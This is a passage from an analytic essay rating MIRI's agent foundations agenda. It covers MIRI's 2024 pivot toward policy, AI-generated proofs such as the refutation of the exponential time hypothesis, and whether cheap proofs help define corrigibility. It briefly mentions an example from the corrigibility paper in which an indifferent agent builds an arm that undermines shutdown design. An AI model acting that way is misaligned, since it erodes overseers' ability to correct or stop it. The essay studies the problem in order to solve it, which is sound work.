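In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that things had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some alignment research.

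This verdict covers the whole alignment field, not agent foundations in particular, and is mainly about time. In a fall 2023 poll, most of the institute's researchers estimated when AI with general human-level ability would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. The institute had earlier said that one of its own programs had "largely failed", but that was an engineering-heavy program it began in 2017.

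Still, the organization had publicly lowered its hopes for the kind of work it was known for. Organizations rarely do this, which makes the verdict more credible. Two of its leading researchers, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, went further. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, for example through brain emulation, and then leave alignment to those smarter people.

Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed. She argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run, and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards. Someone replying to the announcement also disagreed, pointing out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. They added that great ideas can look hopeless until they suddenly work, as with Newton, Darwin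 and Einstein.

The argument from small numbers is good. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 2% chance, all of them would fail about two-thirds of the time, so past failure is weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable. But at those odds, a few more attempts are also unlikely to succeed. The historical argument is weaker because it relies on hand-picked successes, some of which seemed sudden only to outsiders. Darwin, for example, worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it.

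### Stating a problem and proving a theorem

The six theorems in the corrigibility paper all have short proofs, some only a line, but Soares and colleagues lacked a precise statement of what they wanted. The logical induction paper is over 120 pages, much of it proofs, but nobody could start those proofs until someone had thought of the criterion.

AI has recently become very good at proving claims that people have already stated precisely. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was refuted later that month.

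The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches with a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

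2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

for some constant C. The factor multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so for large enough n the method beats 2^(cn) whatever c is. Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Fermat's last theorem stayed open for more than 350 years and the Riemann hypothesis, which also now has a proof, for 167. People worked on both without this kind of help, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a precisely stated problem will stay open now.

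### Does cheap proof help when the definition is missing?

AI should help theorists reject bad definitions. They test a definition by working out its consequences, as Soares and colleagues did when they found that an indifferent agent would build the arm. If thinking of a definition takes two weeks and working out its consequences takes ten, a researcher can try about four a year, or about 26 if AI makes the second step almost instantaneous. It could also look for conflicting requirements. The 17 properties in the logical induction paper form 680 groups of three, far more than people would want to check by hand.

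But a prover needs a precise statement to prove or refute, and the question of how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its creations obedient isn't one. The open problems that AI solved had precise statements, often after decades of human work, and AI still solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given.

A true theorem may also be useless for its intended purpose. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the new method with the best proven speed just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. No computer could store a puzzle that large. The theorem answers the question Impagliazzo and Paturi asked, but it won't help anyone solve a real puzzle. A safety theorem about what an agent does in the limit could be useless in practice for the same reason.

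People may also fail to understand a proof that they have good reason to believe. According to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof he received completely unreadable, and a group is now preparing one that people can follow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of a difficult proof but had nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. An AI designer would need the intuition behind a proof, because real systems rarely match a theorem's assumptions exactly.

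AI might come up with the definitions too. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, will take new techniques that AI won't find alone. But he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, so his doubt is weak evidence.

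A better reason for caution is that people would have to judge for themselves whether a definition of corrigibility matches what they want, as with the specifications in guaranteed-safe AI. An AI that invents a concept while proving a conjecture can tell whether the concept helped by checking whether the proof works, but no similar check exists for the definition.

Making proofs easier to produce probably helps the agenda rule out wrong answers faster, but helps much less with recognizing a right one. The AI progress that makes proofs easier also leaves less time to find a right answer.

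### The ratings

| Feature | Theorems from agreed definitions | A theory that designers can use to align AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal definition | Strong. A researcher can write the goal as a mathematical statement. | Weak. Nobody has an agreed definition of corrigibility, and the intuitive requirements conflict. |
| Maturity | Partial. Logical induction is a solid base, but other questions lack one. | Weak. The agenda has several rival frameworks and no standard core. |
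| Feedback speed | Strong. AI can attempt a proof in days or less, and a computer can check it. | Partial. A counterexample can kill a definition quickly, but nothing confirms a good one. |
| Success test | Strong. Outsiders can check both the statement and the proof. | Weak. No agreed test shows that a theory covers real AI systems. |
| Funding durability | Partial. AI companies pay for mathematics, but not necessarily for these problems. | Partial. The work is cheap, but its best-known sponsor now puts other work first. |
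| Leadership | Partial. One good researcher can lead a proof. | Weak. Nobody chooses or stops projects across the field. |
| Organization | Strong. Separate people can work on separate theorems. | Partial. Small groups suit an open question, but many share the same assumptions. |

Agent foundations is a discovery program, because its researchers are still looking for the right questions. It is also very cheap. Twenty researchers at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, while the Human Brain Project spent about €60 million a year. At that price, a funder can reasonably accept a low chance of success, especially when backing researchers who start from unusual assumptions.

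The ratings for goal definition and maturity should rise if two groups with different starting points arrive at equivalent definitions of corrigibility, as Church and Turing did for calculation. If an AI developer changed a design because of one of the theorems, that would be even better evidence.
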